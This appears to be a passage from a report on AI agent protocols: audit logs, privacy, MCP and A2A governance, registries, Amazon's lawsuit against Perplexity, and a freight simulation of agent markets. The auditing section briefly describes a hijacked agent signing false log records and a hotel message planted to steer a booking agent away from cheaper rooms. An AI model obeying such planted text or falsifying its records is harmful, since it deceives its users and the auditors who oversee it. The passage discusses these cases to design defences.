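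The order of events can matter as much as their content. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. Its owner corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent, which checked the limit only at the start, agrees to a price above the new one. A log of both events would show that the limit changed before the agent agreed to the price, which an investigator could not tell from the current limit alone. Li and Xia therefore recommend recording what was valid when the action took place as well as what is valid when it is inspected. Contracts and courts would determine whether the buyer still has to pay.

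A log can't show whether its entries were true when written. A hijacked agent can sign and log a false record, and the signature may make the record look more trustworthy than it is. Li and Xia call this evidence laundering. The best check is a record from the other company in the transaction, because the two companies have different reasons to lie.

A log cannot show actions that nobody recorded. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a checkpoint that approves or refuses each action an agent attempts and writes a linked record of every decision, with timestamps from an outside service. It argues that an auditor could verify that the log is complete without trusting the operator, but that holds only for actions that go through the checkpoint. Certificate Transparency discourages omissions because browsers reject certificates without a log receipt. A bank could similarly refuse payments from agents that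 lack a receipt, but no one is in a comparable position to block unlogged requests for room rates.

Agent Cards would fit this model better than transactions do. They are already public, and a company could watch a shared log for cards that use its name but list a different address.

### Actions without reasons

A complete log of an agent's actions would show that it booked the more expensive of two hotels, but not why. Including the agent's written reasoning might not reveal the reason either, because an AI model's explanation doesn't always reflect what caused its choice.

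The text an agent received is often better evidence. If a hotel's message told the agent to ignore cheaper rooms, an investigator could find that instruction in the stored message. The investigator could also rerun the task without it, provided the log included the model's version, its settings and everything it had read. The results could still vary from run to run, and if the company rents its model, the provider may have retired it.

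Some harm leaves nothing suspicious in any log. If sellers' agents learned to keep prices high, as the algorithms at German gas stations seem to have done, each log would contain only ordinary price changes. To detect this, Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace monitor prices across all sellers.

### An owner who outlasts the session

In the $500 trip, the payment agent's token expired after a few minutes. A customer may dispute the charge months later, when the session is over and the hotel may have replaced the agent. At the July IETF meeting, Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that auditing is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible for an agent's actions. The proposed group planned to rely on identity standards that provide credentials for programs while they are running, and he asked whether anyone would define a lasting owner. Thomas Hardjono raised the question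 of legal liability and said the American Bar Association was interested.

A container's owner code stays in a public register after a voyage ends. A similar register for agents could name a company or person for each agent and record who took over their obligations after a sale or bankruptcy. A web domain is a poor substitute because its owner can let it lapse and a stranger can then buy it. The register would also need to keep old public keys and the dates they were valid, or nobody could check a signature from two years earlier.

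Records should last as long as someone can bring a claim. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, which apply to many bills of lading, cargo owners generally have a year to sue the carrier. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is shorter.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A full record of a trip could include a passport number, a health condition and the discount a hotel gives one customer but not another. A log that nobody can alter is a bad place for such details, especially where the law lets people have their data erased. Companies have three main ways to limit the exposure:

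| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed records | Each company keeps the content and shares only its hash | Nobody can check a claim if the company has deleted the content |
| Selective disclosure | The company hashes each field separately and reveals only those an auditor needs | The hidden fields may be the important ones |
| Third-party custody | An outside organization holds full copies and releases them under agreed conditions | One break-in could expose many companies' records |

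Hashing alone doesn't hide short or predictable data. A nine-digit passport number has a billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all in minutes and look for a match. The company should add a long random number to each value before hashing it, and keep that number with the original. If the customer asks for erasure, the company can delete both, and the remaining hash is practically useless for guessing the value. *Mandato* uses hashes this way so that a company can reveal a sensitive value later without putting it in the log.

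Selective disclosure lets whoever chooses what to reveal leave out the evidence against themselves. *From Agent Traces to Trust* suggests committing to a trace's structure, meaning its steps, the links between them and their order. An auditor could then detect a missing or reordered step without seeing what any step contained. Li and Xia would also have the company state which fields it left out and for what purpose. These measures reveal omissions, but the auditor still needs the power to demand the missing information.

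Third-party custody avoids that problem and suits large payments, where storing full copies costs little compared with the sum at stake. For everyday tasks, hashed records are cheaper and expose less. A contract could say that a company loses a dispute if it can't produce content matching its hash, which would give it a reason to keep the originals. The customer should get a copy too, as a shipper receives an original bill of lading and doesn't have to ask the carrier for evidence. An agent could give its user a signed record of each purchase.

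## Who controls the agent protocols, and what would prevent capture?

Two Anthropic employees have the final say over MCP, and eight large companies vote on changes to A2A. Either group would have difficulty charging for the protocols themselves, because open licenses let anyone copy and use them. Capture is more likely in the services around the protocols, such as registries, the assistants built into phones, and online stores that can shut out other companies' agents.

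### What the foundation's members pay for

The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025 with three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP; the payments company Block contributed goose, a program for running agents; and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A joined in August 2026, and AAIF now reports more than 250 members (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*).

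A member's influence on the Agentic AI Foundation's board depends on how much it pays in dues. The listed dues are for organizations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and other companies pay up to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Dues | Place on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most eight members) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One elected seat that all Gold members share |
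| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on headcount | No seat listed |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No seat and no vote |

The Platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American. The tier is full, so no other company can buy a guaranteed board seat. A Shopify executive has held the Gold seat since January 2026, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley, who works for AWS, chairs the board.

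The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, but each project keeps control of its own technical direction, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). A Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member screens projects that apply. Under the foundation's *Project Proposals*, a project needs votes from more than half of the whole committee, or five of eight, before it goes to the board.

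So the eight Platinum companies can keep a rival to one of their own protocols out of AAIF, although they can't stop it from operating elsewhere. AAIF has since made entry easier. Projects used to need large-scale production use and maintainers from several organizations, but in September Surtani (2026) announced a "Sandbox" stage for projects too young to meet those requirements.

### Who decides what MCP and A2A contain

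Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives its seats to individuals, not companies, partly to keep any one organization from capturing it, according to its proposal for the system. A group of Core Maintainers votes on the specification. Two Lead Maintainers, whose role MCP describes as "Benevolent Dictator for Life," can veto any decision and appoint or remove the other Core Maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules.

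A rule against company seats doesn't prevent one company from employing all of a protocol's leaders. Both Lead Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Delimarsky took the post in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Maintainer Update* (2026).

There are eight Core Maintainers, including the Lead Maintainers. Changing the governance rules takes two-thirds of them, or six votes. At least three work for Anthropic, so together they could block any change to the rules. To pass one, they would need three more votes and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. The group also includes employees of Amazon and OpenAI.

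The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* sets up a steering committee whose seats belong to companies. Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research each have one employee on the committee, with one vote. Half the committee is a quorum, and most decisions at a meeting need only a majority of those present, so three companies can make these decisions if only four attend.

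The charter calls this arrangement a startup phase. The committee must choose a permanent system to take effect 18 months after the project began, unless it picks another date. A2A moved to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, so the 18 months end in December 2026. The current members decide who will sit on the committee afterwards, including whether they stay.

A2A and MCP both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, but their charters work differently. Google could lose a vote on A2A, which it created, while Anthropic's employees can veto any change to MCP. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) therefore overstates the similarity when it describes its projects as "governed in the same way and in the same place."

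The Apache 2.0 license is a check on both groups because it lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately (fork it). If Anthropic's employees blocked a change that most of the industry wanted, Google, Microsoft and Amazon could fork MCP and bring many users with them. A small company could legally do the same, but few others would follow it, because a protocol is of little use unless others use it too.

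### The other standards bodies

AAIF is one of several places where people write rules for agents, and their ways of deciding differ:

| Body | Who takes part | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | Individuals, with no membership or dues | Rough consensus, confirmed on mailing lists |
| W3C, the web's main standards body | Paying member organizations, though anyone can join its community groups | Consensus among members, then formal review |
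| NIST | US government staff, who invite public comments | The agency decides, and companies can ignore most of its guidance |
| China's national standards system | Committees of companies, institutes and officials | The government approves standards and can make them mandatory |

The IETF is the hardest of these to buy influence in because it doesn't sell seats, but companies can still gain influence by paying many employees to write drafts and attend meetings.

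Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds less direct duplication among these groups than one might expect. One IETF group is designing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, though it would not enforce those terms. Another, Web Bot Auth, is designing a way for bots to prove their identity to websites. W3C's work on agent protocols is at an early stage, and its public mailing list received 14 messages in May 2026 (W3C, *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from May 2026*, 2026).

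Chinese companies also work through the international projects. Huawei is a Gold member of AAIF and uses A2A to connect Celia, its phone assistant, to the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers over A2A, so users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. A2A has thus spread beyond its founders' products, but this also gives Chinese companies a reason to want a say in it, and none sits on its steering committee. If they don't get a say, they could write their own extensions or support a separate national standard.

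### Registries

The owner of a registry that most clients search could charge for listings, rank its own agents first or refuse to list rivals. A dominant registry would be hard to leave because A2A has no standard interface for registries. An agent that moves to another registry may have to register again in a different format, and client developers have to write code for each registry.

No agent registry is known to have abused such a position. Only a few hundred providers are known to publish an Agent Card, so no registry has much power yet. Others may copy and build on MCP's official registry, so an owner who abused it would be fairly easy to replace.

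Web search is a reason to expect agent registries to become concentrated even if the protocols are open. Anyone can crawl the web and build an index, yet Google has handled around 90% of searches for years. A list of agents is easy to copy, but judging which agents are good requires records of their past results, and the busiest registry would have the most.

Several groups are competing to define how clients find agents. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*, counted a dozen drafts related to DAWN, the IETF's discovery proposal, eight of which appeared in July 2026. Their contributors included employees of Huawei, China Mobile, Nokia and Deutsche Telekom. Hayes also listed three rival designs, one from the Linux Foundation. The IETF did not adopt DAWN's charter until after its July meeting.

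DAWN's charter covers basic facts that help a client that already knows who it is looking for. It leaves out search, where a dominant registry would have the most power, such as finding the best plumber's agent in a city.

### Extensions, certificates and defaults

Under the A2A Project's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance*, anyone can publish an extension to A2A. An extension becomes official only if it has a maintainer's sponsorship, a production-quality implementation, an open license and majority approval from the steering committee. Toolkits must leave extensions off until a developer turns them on, and a product can conform to A2A without supporting any.

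These rules don't cover extensions that a company keeps to itself. A company with a very popular agent could mark its own extension as required on the Agent Card, and anyone who wanted to reach that agent would have to support the extension. T-Systems already documents a required extension for its platform, but it is too small in the agent market for that to amount to capture.

The opposite happened with MCP. OpenAI had its own toolkit for showing forms and dashboards inside a chat. In January 2026, according to Nalley, OpenAI and Anthropic combined it with a community project to create MCP Apps, a shared extension that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all support. Developers can now write an interface once for all three.

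Paid certification could also be used to capture a protocol. If large customers bought only certified agents, whoever issued the certificates could charge more than small developers could afford or take longer to approve rivals. USB has a milder form of this, in which a manufacturer has to pass tests and pay for a license to put the official logo on its product. Neither MCP nor A2A requires a certificate to use the protocol, so issuers would gain this power only if customers or regulators began to demand one.

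A company could use default settings to steer users to its own agents without changing the protocol. When a user asks a phone's assistant to book a taxi, the assistant chooses which agent gets the job, and most people will accept its choice. Huawei's Celia already hands tasks to other companies' apps, although there is no evidence that it favors Huawei's own services. Being the default can be worth a lot in search, where Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 for that position on phones and browsers. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly partly through those deals.

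### Amazon against Perplexity

Platforms can also refuse to deal with outside agents. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that it would not authorize this. Perplexity then declined to label the assistant's visits so that Amazon could recognize and block them, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon says Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

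Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. It reasoned that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's tool as an aid, according to *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. No federal appeals court had ruled on agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act before, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

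Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues because the ruling concerned only the temporary order. The judges also limited the ruling to the facts before them and set no broader rule on agents, as Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* reports.

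The decision makes it harder for a store to treat a customer's agent as an intruder, but it doesn't oblige the store to serve one. Amazon can still block any agent it can recognize. If Web Bot Auth succeeds, honest agents will be able to prove who runs them, but that will also make it easier for stores to identify and block competitors' agents.

Amazon has some legitimate reasons for caution about outside agents, since it may have to deal with the customer when an agent orders the wrong thing. It also has its own AI shopping assistant and sells advertising to reach human shoppers, whom an agent would replace. Amazon can keep outside agents away from its store even though its employees chair AAIF's board, vote on A2A and help maintain MCP.

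### When every agent picks the same supplier

Concentration can also arise without anyone wanting it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 trucking companies for 30 days. The agents ran on small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each had one load to send every day:

1. The agent received a list of carriers with their prices, customer ratings, daily capacity and suitability for the route.
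2. It named a first, second and third choice.
3. The platform offered the load to those carriers in order, and the first with room took it. If all three were full, nobody carried the load.
4. Customers rated the carriers, and the carriers adjusted their prices.

A carrier's price for the next day followed this rule, within a minimum and a maximum:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.10 × (D/Q − 1)]

D is the number of tons that shippers asked the carrier to take, including any it turned away, and Q is its daily capacity. A carrier asked to take three times its capacity would therefore raise its price by 20%.

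The paper measures concentration as the three most popular carriers' share of recent first choices. Even demand would give 3/20 = 0.15, and random choice gave 0.18 because some carriers get more picks by chance. On the first day, the agents' figure averaged 0.79, and a single carrier got between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices. As the favorites filled up and became expensive, agents tried others, and concentration settled at 0.42, which the paper puts at roughly 2.4 times the random level. The average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units.

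The agents had not communicated, but they read similar information and weighed it in similar ways. For a given set of carriers, the models from all three companies had the same favorite on day one. Mixing the three models made no clear difference. In the larger set of comparison runs, concentration averaged 0.46 without mixing and 0.41 with it, a gap that could be chance.

List length mattered more. With OpenAI's model, concentration stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 when each agent saw ten carriers or fewer, then rose to 0.40 with 15 and 0.43 with 20. Most of this increase is mechanical, because short random lists rarely all include the same favorite carrier. With Anthropic's model, concentration stayed at or below 0.31 at every length.

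Showing how much capacity each carrier had left that day worked best. It cut concentration from 0.46 to 0.29 and roughly doubled shippers' average gain, from 0.19 to 0.41. Showing the carriers' true reliability instead of their ratings had no detectable effect, but reliability never affected deliveries in this simulation, so that result is weak evidence about real markets.

Random choice is also a weak baseline. Sensible human buyers would favor cheap, reliable carriers too, and the study had no human buyers, so it can't show that agents concentrate a market more than people do. Carriers in the simulation also couldn't buy more trucks. A real carrier that agents favored could expand to meet the extra demand, so its lead might last longer than it did in the simulation.

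Still, the experiment shows how much depends on whoever runs the registry. The operator decides how many agents a client sees and what the client learns about each, and so could concentrate a market by accident. Adding a field for spare capacity would be easy, but an agent could understate it to seem scarce.

### The case that open protocols prevent monopolies

The AI Disclosures Project's *Protocols and Power* (2025, first titled "Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies"), by Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Ilan Strauss, argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, so companies now compete on what they know about each user, such as past conversations, files and preferences. More use brings better results, which attract more users and more data. If users can't take that data to another service, they are locked in to the one they have.

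In their view, MCP weakens this lock-in because any application that supports it can reach any service with an MCP server. A user who switches assistants can connect the new one to the same calendar and files. A small company can also use connections that others have built.

The three authors recognize a large gap in this, because MCP reaches only what a service chooses to expose. They reported in July 2025 that Salesforce was limiting access to Slack, which it owns, by Glean, a company that searches across workplace software, while launching a competing product. OpenAI did not let other developers read what ChatGPT remembered about a user, even with the user's consent. AI companies can also cut off a rival's access to their models, as Anthropic temporarily did to the coding application Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it.

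They also concede that the web and email protocols let anyone enter the market, yet Google came to dominate both browsers and email. The open standard for containers also failed to prevent shipping cartels or the industry's concentration today. The premise about models is also only partly right, because the best freely available models still trail the strongest by some months.

The title therefore overstates the case, though the article is more careful. An open protocol makes it cheaper to enter a market and to leave a supplier, which is useful even in a market as concentrated as email. But nothing in the histories of email or shipping suggests that a protocol alone limits how large the biggest companies become.

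### What each remedy would cost

**Royalty-free patents** prevent the most direct form of capture, which is charging for the protocol. Sea-Land did this for containers by releasing its patents, and the Apache 2.0 license does much of the same for agents. Under it, contributors to MCP or A2A license, for free, any of their patents that their contributions would infringe. The license doesn't bind companies that contributed nothing, and it may not protect a program that someone writes from scratch to follow the specification. W3C covers that case by requiring members of a working group to license essential patents to anyone who implements the standard. The drawback is that companies with valuable patents might refuse to take part.

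Independent conformance tests would make paid certification less powerful and show when a large company's product departs from the standard. Somebody has to pay for the tests and update them for each version of the standard. If the eight companies on A2A's committee ran them, they could favor the way their own products work, so a separate body should run them and publish the test code. The tests would not detect a registry that ranks unfairly or a store that turns agents away.

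A client that can search several registries through a common interface doesn't depend on any one of them. However, each registry has to keep out fake agents separately, which duplicates work, and a scammer expelled from one can move to another. Registries could share warnings through a common blacklist, but someone could capture that list too. This approach also needs a common search interface, which A2A lacks and DAWN's charter leaves out.

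**Portable identities and histories** would make it easier to leave a dominant registry or marketplace. An agent whose identity is tied to its owner's web domain can already move, but its ratings usually don't move with it. Customers could sign their reviews so that an agent could take them to a new marketplace, though its owner could hide the bad ones or pay friends to write good ones. Users need portability too, and Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss want them to be able to move an assistant's memory to a competitor. That memory can include a person's illnesses and family troubles, so an export to the wrong company could do more harm than the lock-in.

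**Limits on voting blocs** would guard the specifications against capture. The programming language Python, which MCP's rules cite as a model, allows at most two of its five steering council members to share an employer. MCP has no such limit. Control of other agent protocols is more lopsided. The Universal Commerce Protocol, for shopping agents, reserves eight of the twelve votes on its technical council for its founders, Google and Shopify, whose representatives elect the other four members.

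Limiting how many seats one company can hold could exclude the people who know a young protocol best, because the company that invented it often employs them. MCP could keep them and still require a Lead Maintainer from another company to agree to any veto. Seat limits can't stop companies from coordinating their votes, and they don't affect who controls registries, defaults or stores.

**Competition law** is the only one of these remedies that can force a company to open its platform or change a default. The European Union has done this to WhatsApp, and its payment services law requires banks to give licensed companies free access to a customer's account data if the customer agrees. Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss propose a similar duty for the largest platforms and AI companies. Regulators would have to define which data the duty covers and decide who can safely receive it, which is harder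 for conversations than for bank transactions.

Competition law is also slow. The US government sued Google over search in October 2020, and a court ruled almost four years later that Google had broken the law. Agent markets could tip in less time. Competition law can do little about the pattern in the freight experiments either, because agents that independently prefer the same carrier have made no agreement for a court to forbid.
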